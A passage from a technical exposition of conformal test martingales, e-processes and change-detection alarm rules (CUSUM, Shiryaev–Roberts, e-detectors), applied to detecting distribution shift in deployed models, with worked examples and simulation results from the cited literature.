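For $N = 1{,}000$, the factor is about 47,400. An event with an upper IID probability of one in a million therefore has a conformal upper probability of at most about 0.047. If someone names such an event in advance and it happens, a suitable conformal martingale multiplies its capital by at least 21.

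Whether the loss is small depends on the scale. Kolmogorov's theory of random sequences measures evidence on a logarithmic scale and often ignores differences of order $\log N$. Vovk quotes Kolmogorov as saying "we should not be afraid of logarithms". On this scale, the factor of 47,400 amounts to less than 16 bits, while a single sequence of 1,000 digits can provide 1,000 bits of evidence against the IID assumption.

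On Jeffreys's scale, reducing the factor from a million to 21 weakens the evidence from far beyond "decisive" to "strong". If the upper IID probability is one in 10,000, the bound is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Vovk considers the inequalities far too crude to be meaningful in practice and asks for exact ones.

Particular events can do much better than the general bound. The table gives three examples for 1,000 digits.

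| Event | Upper IID probability | Upper exchangeability probability | Conformal upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given sequence with 500 1s | 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| All 0s come before all 1s, with at least one of each | 0.00037 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Exactly 500 1s | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |

The second event is a complete and permanent change from 0s to 1s at an unknown time. The general bound guarantees nothing for it, but the accounts cost only about 0.002 in total, so a conformal gambler can multiply the capital by about 500. The third event is evidence against the IID assumption, but no conformal martingale can detect it, because the event is certain under some exchangeable distribution.

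The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but the strategy is rarely practical because it may need an account for each of an astronomical number of sequences.

### Why the gambler must not see the data

The gambler in these arguments sees the p-values but not the digits. Whether a bet is fair depends on what the gambler knows. Probability theorists call the record of what is known at each time a filtration.

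If the gambler could see all the digits, no useful martingale would exist. Suppose the capital after some history is $M$, and the next toss will change it to $M_1$ after a 1 and to $M_0$ after a 0. The bet has to be fair for every possible bias $p$ of the coin:

$$p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0 = M \quad\text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This is possible only if $M_1 = M_0 = M$, so the capital never changes. A supermartingale may lose money on average, so its condition has "≤" in place of "=". Biases close to 1 then imply $M_1 \le M$ and biases close to 0 imply $M_0 \le M$, so the capital can fall but never rise.

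Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) explain this result geometrically in *Testing exchangeability*. A supermartingale valid for two distributions is also valid if the data switch from one to the other partway through, at a time that may depend on the digits so far. Switching repeatedly among coins of different biases can produce any distribution on binary sequences. A supermartingale valid for every coin is therefore valid for every distribution, and cannot provide evidence against any of them.

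The betting game gives the same answer. Its upper probabilities allow a new choice of distribution after every history, and exchangeability does not limit the chance of a 1 at the next toss. Forecaster can therefore only quote the price interval from 0 to 1, and Skeptic can never profit at those prices. Exchangeability does restrict the sequence as a whole, but Skeptic cannot exploit that restriction by betting on the digits round by round.

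Conformal martingales exist because the gambler has less information. Two tosses of a fair coin, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, illustrate this. The first p-value is uniform whether the first toss is heads or tails, so the gambler learns nothing from it and does not bet. The gambler then stakes everything on a ticket that pays 2 if the second p-value is at most 0.5.

| First two tosses | Range of the second p-value | Expected capital |
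|---|---|---|
| Tails, heads | 0 to 0.5 | 2 |
| Tails, tails | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Heads, heads | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Heads, tails | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely and the expected capital averages 1, so the ticket is fair to someone who has seen only the first p-value. To someone who has seen the first toss, it is worth 1.5 on average after tails and 0.5 after heads.

Hiding the digits works only if ties are also broken at random. Vovk points out that if a martingale used no random numbers, the gambler could work out the binary digits from changes in its capital, because whenever it bet, one digit would have to raise the capital and the other lower it. Random tie-breaking prevents this. It often has little effect on the size of the capital, but without it the martingale could not exist.

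### What a user who sees the data can rely on

The people who run a monitor usually see the raw data too. They can still rely on Ville's inequality, because the probability that the capital ever reaches a given threshold does not depend on who sees the data.

Users may lose the guarantee that the expected capital at the time they stop is at most 1. In the two-toss example, suppose the user sees the coin, stops before the bet if the first toss is heads, and lets the gambler continue if it is tails. The expected capital is then (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The capital at such a stopping time is not a valid e-value, so averaging it with other e-values or multiplying it by new ones could overstate the evidence.

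One can recover a valid e-value at some cost. By Ville's inequality, 1 divided by the highest capital so far is a p-value that remains valid however the user decides to stop. Shafer's conversion rule turns it into the e-value

$$\sqrt{\text{highest capital so far}} - 1.$$

If a user stops after seeing the raw data and the highest capital so far is 100, they can report an e-value of 9. This correction isn't necessary if the decision to stop depends only on the p-values.

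### E-processes

Ramdas and colleagues instead let users see all the data. They replace the martingale with an e-process, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution in the hypothesis. The bets of an e-process only have to be fair or unfavourable when judged from the start, whereas those of a martingale must be fair after each history.

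To build an e-process, imagine a separate gambler for each possible bias of the coin. Each bets against that one bias, using a likelihood ratio, and we report the capital of the poorest. If the data really come from a coin with bias $p$, the reported capital is never more than that of the gambler betting against $p$, whose expected capital is at most 1 at any stopping time. The gamblers all use the same alternative distribution, so the poorest is the one betting against the bias that fits the data best:

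$$E_t = \frac{\text{probability of the data under the alternative}}{\text{largest probability of the data under any IID coin}}.$$

Suppose the alternative is that the digits alternate, starting with 0. After 01, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/4, so the e-process equals 4. After 01010, it is about 29. For a fair coin, the e-process equals 1 after an initial 0, but its expected value after the next toss is 2, so it is not a martingale. Half the time, however, the first digit is 1 and the e-process falls to zero and stays there, so its expected value after two tosses, calculated from the start, is exactly 1.

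A realistic alternative is less specific. Ramdas and colleagues consider Markov chains, in which the chance of a 1 depends on the previous observation. They average the numerator over all such chains, with weights based on Jeffreys's prior. This average is smaller than the numerator for the best-fitting chain by a factor that grows only in proportion to the number of observations. If the long-run frequency of 1s after 1s differs from that after 0s, the e-process grows exponentially. When 1s follow 1s 60% of the time and 0s 40% of the time, it grows by about 2% per observation.

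The e-process can also miss obvious patterns. In the sequence 00110011…, each digit is followed equally often by 0 and by 1, so the e-process tends to zero. An e-process whose alternative lets the chance of a 1 depend on the last two digits would detect this pattern, and one can average e-processes with longer and longer memories. But no method can detect every departure from exchangeability, because if only the first toss has a different bias, for example, that single observation can't reliably reveal it.

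The e-process needs no random numbers, and it remains an e-value when the user looks at the raw data to decide when to stop. However, it requires the largest probability of the data under any IID distribution, which is easy to calculate for coin tosses but not for labelled photographs. Conformal martingales need only a score, so they extend easily to such data.

### Simulations with binary data

The general inequalities allow conformal martingales to lose a lot of evidence, but simulations suggest that good ones lose much less. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) uses an example from Ramdas and colleagues with 10,000 independent digits, where the probability of a 1 is 0.1 for the first 5,000 digits and 0.4 for the rest.

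His benchmark was the e-process above with the true distribution as the alternative, and he designed a conformal martingale using the same knowledge. It starts betting at the change, when it multiplies its capital by 4 if the p-value is at most 0.1 and by 0.67 otherwise. The 1s become less surprising as more arrive, and by the last digit the two factors are 1.6 and 0.8.

| Method | Knows the two probabilities and the time of the change | Final capital |
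|---|---|---|
| E-process benchmark | Yes | 10²⁵⁸·⁹ |
| Tailored conformal martingale | Yes | 10²⁵⁵·⁸ |
| Sleeper/Chooser conformal martingale | No | 10¹⁹⁴·⁹ |

The tailored martingale finished a factor of about 1,200 below the benchmark, while the combined inequality allows a factor of 1.5 million between the IID and conformal upper probabilities at this length. The Sleeper/Chooser keeps most of its money in cash at first and moves 0.1% of the remaining cash at each step into 9,801 accounts, each with its own guess about the change. It finished much further below the benchmark, though its final capital was still overwhelming evidence against the IID assumption. The larger shortfall is probably due in part to each account keeping the same guess while the overall share of 1s rises from 10% to 25%.

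In *Conformal testing*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021) turned to Markov chains. The Simple Jumper did poorly, as expected when the two digits remain equally common and only their order is unusual. Their "Bayes–Kelly" martingale uses the past p-values to infer which digits probably occurred, and bets on the next p-value accordingly. It came very close to the likelihood-ratio benchmarks. With 1,000 observations and weak dependence between digits, it also finished well above the e-process of Ramdas and colleagues. But the martingale was given the true transition probabilities, while the e-process covers all Markov chains, so the result does not show that conformal betting is better.

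A simpler version guesses that the last digit was 1 if the last p-value was at most 0.5. If 1s follow 1s 90% of the time, it then multiplies its capital by 1.8 when the next p-value is also at most 0.5 and by 0.2 otherwise. This version is much faster to compute, but it ended with clearly less capital when the dependence was strong.

### How little prediction loses

The gap between the IID and exchangeability assumptions also means that a method valid only for IID data might exclude false labels more strongly than a conformal predictor can. Suppose we have seen 99 zeros in a row and want to know how strong the evidence can be against the next digit being 1. No coin, however biased, gives 99 zeros followed by a 1 a probability above 0.0037, so an e-value valid for IID data can be as large as 270, while the limit under exchangeability is 100.

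Vovk (2025), in *Set and functional prediction*, proves that the loss is typically not much worse than this. He starts with any e-predictor $E$ that is valid for IID data and divides it by its average over all orderings of the observations, including the new one:

$$E^{X} = \frac{E}{\text{average of } E \text{ over all orderings}}.$$

The result is valid under exchangeability. If $E$ does not depend on the order of the training data, as is the case for most prediction methods, $E^X$ is already a conformal e-predictor.

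With two possible labels, let $r$ be the ratio $E/E^X$ for the false label. Vovk shows that $r/e$, where $e \approx 2.72$, is at most some e-variable for the IID assumption. By Markov's inequality, $r$ reaches $20e$, or about 54, with probability at most 5%. Vovk also proves that the constant $e$ cannot be improved.

The loss is small, even though the gap between the two assumptions can be as large as 10⁴³², because exchangeability ignores only evidence that the unordered bag of observations doesn't look IID. When the true data are IID, putting in a false label changes just one item in the bag, which rarely makes the bag look very strange. The constant $e$ appears because the proof changes each of the $n+1$ labels independently with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the chance of changing exactly one is at least $1/e$.

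If there are more than two labels, the same bound holds for the average of $r$ over the false labels. To cover every false label at once, we must multiply the bound by the number of false labels. With ten labels, the 5% bound rises from 54 to about 490. In an earlier paper, Vovk showed that some dependence on the number of labels is unavoidable. The 2025 theorem also applies to regression, where the average can use any distribution over labels, even one that depends on the new observation, but the theorem does not guarantee the bound for any single label.

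The guarantees are weaker for predictors that depend on the order of the training data. One then has to average over that order too, which raises the 5% bound on the loss from 54 to about 1,090 when there are two labels. For p-values, Vovk's theorem also converts them to e-values and back. With a suitable conversion rule chosen in advance, if an IID method gives the false label a p-value of one in a million, the conformal p-value is below about 0.041, except with probability at most 5%. These are worst-case bounds, and Vovk leaves open whether anyone can exploit the remaining difference in practice.

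The theorems assume that the true data are IID and that only the candidate label is wrong, but a monitor has to detect data that are not IID. For a monitor, the full gap can matter in a batch of fixed size, as it does when exactly 500 of 1,000 digits are 1s. It matters less in a stream with no fixed end, because if the stream remains exchangeable however long it runs, de Finetti's theorem implies that there is no departure from IID to detect.

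## Rules for raising an alarm

A conformal test martingale measures the evidence against exchangeability, and an alarm rule specifies how much evidence justifies an investigation or retraining. The simplest rule fixes a threshold $c$ in advance and raises an alarm when the gambler's capital $S_n$ first reaches it. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this rule ever raises a false alarm is at most $1/c$.

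### Capital lost before a late change

The fixed threshold works well at first but takes longer to detect a change as time passes, because the gambler keeps losing money while nothing is wrong. At the rate of loss in the simulations of Vovk and colleagues, a gambler who starts with 1 and uses the Simple Jumper strategy typically has about 10⁻¹⁷ left after 10,000 observations. On red wine, the same strategy's capital grew by about 11% per wine on average. At that rate, the gambler would need about 400 red wines to get back to 1 and about 45 more to reach 100.

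Strategies that keep some money in cash also lose, though they can lose more slowly, as on the shuffled postal digits. Vovk (2021) recounts in *Testing Randomness Online* that Kolmogorov and Albert Shiryaev rejected the fixed threshold in January 1959 or soon afterwards. They had been talking to Yurii Kobzarev, the founder of Soviet radar research.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Two standard rules avoid the problem by looking at how much the capital has grown since some earlier time. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, takes the largest growth since any earlier time:

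$$\gamma_n = \max_{0 \le i < n} \frac{S_n}{S_i}.$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, from the 1960s, adds up the growth since every earlier time:

$$R_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{S_n}{S_i}.$$

Each rule raises an alarm when its statistic reaches $c$, and then starts afresh with the next observation. Both statistics start at 0, and they are easy to update:

$$\gamma_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\max(\gamma_{n-1}, 1), \qquad R_n = \frac{S_n}{S_{n-1}}\,(R_{n-1} + 1).$$

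Suppose a new gambler arrives with a capital of 1 before each observation, and all the gamblers place the same bets. The CUSUM statistic is the richest gambler's capital, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the gamblers' total capital. Whenever the change comes, one gambler has just arrived and has no losses to recover.

Suppose a fair bet pays 2 if the p-value is at most 1/3 and 0.5 otherwise. The first three p-values are above 1/3 and the next four are below it.

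| Observation | Bet pays | Capital | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 21 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 44 |

With a threshold of 10, Shiryaev–Roberts raises an alarm at the sixth observation and CUSUM at the seventh. The original gambler's capital would need to double three more times to reach 10. Shiryaev–Roberts never raises an alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold, because its sum includes the largest ratio. For the same reason, it raises more false alarms.

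The recursions use only the latest payoff, $S_n/S_{n-1}$. This matters because the capital eventually becomes too small for a computer to store. When Vovk and colleagues computed the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic directly from the capital, the calculation failed shortly before the 200,000th observation.

### The time to a false alarm

Let τ be the time of the first Shiryaev–Roberts alarm when the data are IID, so that every alarm is false. Each bet is fair given the earlier p-values, so the payoff $S_n/S_{n-1}$ has a conditional expectation of 1, and the recursion gives

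$$\mathbb{E}[R_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}] = R_{n-1} + 1.$$

In other words, the gamblers' total capital grows on average only by the 1 that each newcomer brings. The difference $R_n - n$ is therefore a martingale that starts at 0. Its expected value is still 0 if we stop at the alarm or at a fixed time $L$, whichever comes first. Since $R_n$ is never negative, and is at least $c$ at an alarm,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\tau, L)] = \mathbb{E}[R_{\min(\tau, L)}] \ge c\,P(\tau \le L).$$

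If an alarm is certain to come eventually, the right-hand side tends to $c$ as $L$ grows, so $\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge c$. If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is infinite. CUSUM never raises its first alarm before $\tau$, so the bound holds for CUSUM too. The expected time to the first false alarm, here $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, is called the average run length.

The same inequality limits early false alarms. Since $\min(\tau, L)$ is at most $L$, the probability of a false alarm within the first $L$ observations is at most $L/c$. With a threshold of a million, for example, the probability of a false alarm within the first 10,000 observations is at most 1%.

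The bound on the average run length is nearly exact for Shiryaev–Roberts. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper 100,000 times on uniform p-values with a threshold of a million. The average time to an alarm was 1.125 million observations, slightly more than the bound because the statistic usually overshoots the threshold. Individual times varied widely, and a quarter of the alarms came within the first 320,000 observations.

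For CUSUM, the bound is very conservative. With a threshold of 400,000, only about 0.8% of the simulated runs had a false alarm within a million observations. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the extreme example of a gambler who never bets. Every ratio $S_n/S_i$ is then 1, so the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic equals $n$ and reaches $c$ after $c$ observations, whatever the data. The CUSUM statistic stays at 1 and never triggers an alarm. Because the bound is so conservative, it makes sense to set CUSUM's threshold by simulation.

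If a monitor restarts after every alarm, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most $1/c$. Writing $A_n$ for the number of alarms in the first $n$ observations, Vovk proves that for IID data, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{A_n}{n} \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

A bound on the average run length does not by itself limit how often alarms occur in the long run. Suppose the wait before the $k$th alarm is $(c-1)k^2 + 1$ observations with probability $1/k^2$ and otherwise a single observation. Every wait then has expected value $c$, but long waits become so rare that from some point on, every observation triggers an alarm. To rule this out, Vovk's proof adds an alarm whenever $L$ observations have passed without one. This never delays an alarm, and it limits each wait to at most $L$ observations, so a law of large numbers applies to the waits. Their long-run average is at least $c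 - c^2/L$, which tends to $c$ as $L$ grows.

### A bounded chance or a bounded rate

The fixed threshold makes even one false alarm unlikely, however long the monitoring runs. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts only keep false alarms infrequent, and anyone who runs them long enough should expect one.

Any rule with the stronger guarantee may never detect some real changes. Suppose a rule has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm when the data are IID, and a fair coin starts to land heads with probability 0.6 after ten tosses. If the coin had been biased this way from the start, the tosses would have been IID, so the rule would have had at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm. Any sequence of ten tosses is at least 0.5¹⁰/0.6¹⁰ = 0.16 times as probable with the fair coin as with the biased one. The rule therefore has at least a 0.16 × 0.95, or 15%, chance of never detecting the real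 change, so its expected delay is infinite.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a general version of this argument. They also show that a rule with the stronger guarantee can still detect a change quickly with high probability if the change comes late enough. One way to build such a rule is to divide a single stake among the restarted bets. When the change is in the mean and the data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, this rule's delay bound has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

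A bound on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a medical device, and published claims that a dataset is not exchangeable. A bound on the rate of false alarms suits a monitor that runs for years, if a false alarm leads only to an inspection or an unnecessary retraining.

Vovk and colleagues propose a retraining schedule for each kind of guarantee. Under the variable schedule, the user sets the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold to the predictor's target lifespan, such as a million observations, and retrains when the alarm is raised. If nothing changes, the average lifespan is close to the target, but the retraining date is unpredictable. Under the fixed schedule, the user sets the date in advance and retrains earlier only if there is strong evidence of a change. Simulations give a CUSUM threshold that a single martingale has at most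 a 1% chance of reaching before that date if nothing changes. The user runs three martingales and retrains early only if at least two reach the threshold. The expected number of false alarms among the three is at most 0.03, so by Markov's inequality the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%.

Both schedules also use the fixed threshold of 100, which is faster at the start. Vovk and colleagues estimate that a CUSUM rule whose threshold rises as $4n$ becomes faster after about 900 observations. Their wine experiments switched from white to red wines after 1,000 observations, close to this crossover. With a random forest and signed errors, the median delay was 70 red wines for the fixed threshold of 100, 68 for CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000, and 64 for Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of a million.

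Even a restarted bet stops growing once the record includes many red wines. With support vector regression and absolute errors, each rule raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines in at least a quarter of its runs.

### E-detectors

The proof for Shiryaev–Roberts needs only one property of the statistic, and Shin and colleagues turn this property into a definition. An e-detector is a nonnegative process $M$ such that, when nothing has changed,

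$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau] \quad \text{for every stopping time } \tau.$$

When the data's distribution never changes, the expected value of an e-process at any stopping time $\tau$ is at most 1, whereas that of an e-detector $M$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. If we raise an alarm at the first time $\tau$ when $M$ reaches $c$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $c$, so the average run length $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is also at least $c$.

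One can build an e-detector by starting a new e-process at every observation and taking the sum or maximum of all those started so far. The e-processes can test hypotheses other than exchangeability. Shin and colleagues monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's score minus its opponent's in each game from 2010 to 2018. They tested the hypothesis that this difference averaged at most −1, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 points in either direction. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

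An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a user can hedge between several betting strategies. For conformal detectors, this holds when they all bet on the same p-values. It may not hold when they use different scores, because each bet is fair given that detector's own past p-values but may not be fair given the other detectors' past p-values as well.

Every e-detector also limits early false alarms, which a long average run length alone does not do. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first observation with probability 1/2 and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is 4. An e-detector with a threshold of 4 raises a false alarm at the first observation with probability at most 1/4. More generally, if the threshold is $c$ and someone stops monitoring at a time $\sigma$, which may depend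 on the data, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]/c$. Ramdas proves that every alarm rule with this property comes from an e-detector.

This protection is a disadvantage if a change is likely at the very start. For normal observations whose mean may rise by one standard deviation, a rule with an average run length of 100 that accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation detects an immediate change at once 39% of the time. An e-detector with a threshold of 100 can do so at most about 9% of the time. However, the early-alarm rule has a worst-case expected delay of 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a rule with the same average run length that treats all observations alike.

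### Why CUSUM's optimality does not carry over

When the distributions before and after the change are both known, one can apply CUSUM to their likelihood ratio. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM then has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule with the same average run length. The worst case covers every possible time of change and all possible data before it. For an average run length $c$, the smallest worst-case delay is roughly $\log c$ divided by the relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old one. If a fair coin starts to land heads with probability 0.6, the delay is about 460 tosses for $c = 10{,}000$.

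Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, extend the lower bound on the delay to cases where the old distribution is known only to belong to some set. The bound then uses the smallest relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to any member of the set. If the set contains every IID distribution, it also contains the new one, so this minimum is zero.

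The worst-case criterion is useless in this situation. If the change comes before the first observation, the whole stream is IID from the new distribution, and no rule can distinguish it from a stream without a change. So any rule with an average run length of at least $c$ has an expected delay of at least $c$ in this case. A rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at observation $c$ has a worst-case delay of $c$, so it is optimal by this criterion.

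*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) considers rules whose chance of a false alarm by time $n$ is at most $n/c$, and determines when their worst-case delays can be of order $\log c$. Such delays are possible only if there is a countable list of events, each about a finite block of observations, such that every possible new distribution gives at least one event on the list a higher probability than any old distribution does. No IID distribution can meet this condition if the old distribution may be any IID distribution.

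Useful results are still possible when a change follows a long normal record. For the changes in mean described above, Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay of their average-run-length rule on normally distributed data is asymptotically at most $2\log c/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations. With a shift of one standard deviation and $c = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 18 observations.

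Vovk and colleagues design the bets from guessed distributions, which they call a soft model, and measure the speed of conformal CUSUM only under those distributions. Vovk does not claim that any conformal alarm rule is optimal. The hypothesis of IID data is very large and has no specified alternative, and the nonconformity score can come from any learning algorithm, including a neural network.

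## Monitoring deployed models for distribution shift

Users of a deployed model often learn the true labels late or never, so its accuracy can fall for a long time before anyone notices. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a common substitute for tracking accuracy, in which the user computes a score from each input alone, such as the classifier's confidence, and raises an alarm when the scores no longer look like those from normal operation. A conformal test martingale can bet on such scores, but it has several weaknesses in long deployments.

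### How shifted data come to look normal

A standard conformal test martingale ranks each new observation among all those seen so far. After a shift, the shifted observations join this comparison pool, so later ones look less and less unusual. This effect, known as test-time contamination, is why the capital of even a restarted bet eventually stopped growing on the red wine data.

Suppose the shift comes after $T$ normal observations, and let the p-value be the share of the pool that lies below the new score. For the $\ell$-th shifted observation $X$, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits this share into an old part and a new part:

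$$p_{T+\ell} = \frac{T\,\hat F_T(X) + V_\ell}{T+\ell}.$$

Here $\hat F_T(X)$ is the share of the normal observations below $X$. The term $V_\ell$ counts the earlier shifted observations below $X$, plus a random number between 0 and 1 for $X$ itself. Shifted observations all come from the same distribution, so $V_\ell$ averages $\ell/2$. If a shifted observation ranks at $\frac12 + d$ among the normal ones on average, its average p-value is therefore

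$$\frac12 + \frac{T}{T+\ell}\,d.$$

After $T$ shifted observations, half of the signal is gone.

Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, simulated 400 normal observations followed by 2,000 whose mean was one standard deviation higher. For a shift of this size, $d$ is 0.26, so the formula gives an average p-value of 0.76 right after the shift, 0.63 after 400 shifted observations, and 0.54 at the end. Their plots show the same decline towards 0.5.

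This dilution can prevent detection of a small shift altogether. Without dilution, a gambler who bets on the average p-value can add at most about $6d^2$ per observation to the logarithm of the capital. With dilution, the gains total only about $6d^2T$, however long the stream runs. If $T$ is 400 and $d$ is 0.03, the total is about 2.2, so the capital typically grows by a factor of at most 9 and would reach 20 only by chance. Shaer and colleagues note that standard conformal martingales have no general guarantee of ever detecting a shift.

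### A tax on every bet

Comparing all new observations with the same reference set, collected before deployment, makes the p-values dependent. If the reference scores are slightly low by chance, new scores will keep ranking slightly high, and a gambler who notices this will accumulate wealth even if the distribution hasn't shifted.

With $n$ reference scores, the average rank of normal data typically misses 0.5 by about $1/\sqrt{12n}$. A gambler who has learned the direction of this error can increase the logarithm of their capital by about $1/(2n)$ per observation, so the capital grows 20-fold after roughly $6n$ observations. With 1,000 reference scores, a false alarm would occur after about 6,000 observations. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, a martingale that ignored this error exceeded its 5% false-alarm limit even with large reference sets.

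Their solution, the conditional conformal test martingale, taxes each bet. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the reference scores at or below the new score. The gambler chooses a stake $\eta$, positive to bet on high ranks and negative to bet on low ones, and the capital is multiplied by

$$b(\hat p) = 1 + \eta\,(\hat p - 0.5) - |\eta|\,\epsilon.$$

The tax rate $\epsilon$ is a bound on how far any rank in the reference set can be from the true one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides such a bound, which holds for all possible scores at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

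$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 reference scores and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives $\sqrt{3.69/2000}$, or about 0.043. With a stake of $\eta = 1$, a new score that ranks at 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.4 − 0.043 = 1.357, and one that ranks at 0.5 multiplies it by 0.957.

The taxed bet is never favourable if there is no shift. The true rank of a normal observation is uniform, so it averages 0.5. The estimated rank differs from the true rank by at most $\epsilon$, so the average of $\eta(\hat p - 0.5)$ is at most $|\eta|\epsilon$, and the tax subtracts this amount. If the bound $\epsilon$ holds for the reference set, Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$. Averaged over all reference sets, the limit is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\delta$, or 9.75% if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%.

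The drawback is that the monitor can't detect small shifts. No fixed stake can profit in the long run unless the average rank of the shifted data differs from 0.5 by more than $\epsilon$. The next table gives the corresponding smallest detectable shift in the mean of normally distributed scores, assuming that the reference set is typical and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Reference scores | Tax rate | Smallest detectable shift (standard deviations) |
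|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.061 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.08 |

Shaer and colleagues prove that if a shift exceeds this limit, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability 1. If the shift is present from the first observation, the expected delay is at most of order $\Delta^{-2}\ln(1/(\alpha\Delta))$, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the average rank's distance from 0.5 exceeds the limit.

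They tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. With 500 or more clean reference images, the conditional martingale detected the corruptions faster than the standard one. With 100 reference images it was not faster, and nine of its 150 runs ended without an alarm after 37,500 corrupted images, compared with four for the standard martingale.

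A flat tax on every bet is also cruder than it needs to be. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ones, so that the gambler can bet at the correct odds. If the scores have no ties, this distribution is simple. The depot's nine calibration errors divide the line into ten gaps, and the first new error is equally likely to fall into each. Suppose that three of the first five new errors exceed the largest calibration error. Without any shift, the probability that the next one does so too is

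$$\frac{1+3}{10+5} \approx 0.27.$$

The probability has risen from 0.10 because the large errors suggest that the nine calibration errors happened to be small. Kuang and Xia report that their bets detect shift better than the taxed bets do, on both synthetic and real data. Their bets can also target a change in spread. A gambler who bets only on the average rank would miss such a change, because the average stays at 0.5.

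They also prove that the number of reference scores limits the power of any method that works for all distributions, however long the stream runs. The ranks give only the share of new data that falls into each gap between reference scores, and an unlucky reference set could produce the same shares without a shift.

### Shifts after a long normal record

Most models work normally for a long time before anything goes wrong, and the gambler's losses accumulate during that time. With 1,000 reference scores and a small fixed stake η, the gambler loses about 0.043η per normal observation and gains about 0.217η per observation after a shift of one standard deviation. After 4,000 normal observations, the gambler needs about 800 shifted ones to recover the loss.

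Shaer and colleagues avoid most of this loss by adjusting the stake as data arrive and setting small stakes to zero, but their learning rule then reacts slowly to a late shift. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, its capital was still close to 1 after 4,000 normal observations, but the rule needed many shifted observations to move the stake away from zero. The rule also has several settings whose best values depend on when the shift will come, which the user does not know.

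Liu and colleagues treat the choice of stake as an investment problem with three assets. Cash always keeps its value. The "up" asset is the largest permitted bet on high ranks, and the "down" asset is the largest on low ranks. A moderate bet on high ranks is a mixture of cash and the up asset. With a tax rate of 0.043, a rank of 0.9 multiplies money in the up asset by 1.66 and money in the down asset by 0.18. A rank of 0.5 multiplies both by 0.92.

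This allows the use of the universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover proposed for investors in 1991. It spreads the money over all fixed mixtures of the assets and leaves each share invested in its mixture, with no settings to tune. After $k$ rounds, its wealth is at least $1/(2k+1)$ of what the best mixture would have reached, whatever the returns were.

To cope with the unknown time of the shift, Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio at every observation. All the portfolios share a single initial unit of capital, and each keeps its share in cash until its turn comes. The share reserved for observation $s$ is

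$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+1)} - \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(s+2)}.$$

These shares add up to 1 and shrink very slowly. The first portfolio gets 37% of the capital, and the one that starts after 4,000 observations gets about 2.5 millionths. The later portfolios add no new capital, unlike those in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, so Ville's inequality still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

To reach a threshold of 20 on its own, a portfolio with 2.5 millionths of the capital must multiply its share by about 8 million. Capital grows exponentially after a shift. In the simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the best fixed stake added about 0.26 to the logarithm of the capital per observation. At that rate, growth by a factor of 8 million takes about 60 observations. The median delay was shorter, at 54, because the other portfolios' winnings also count.

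### Why the delay has to grow

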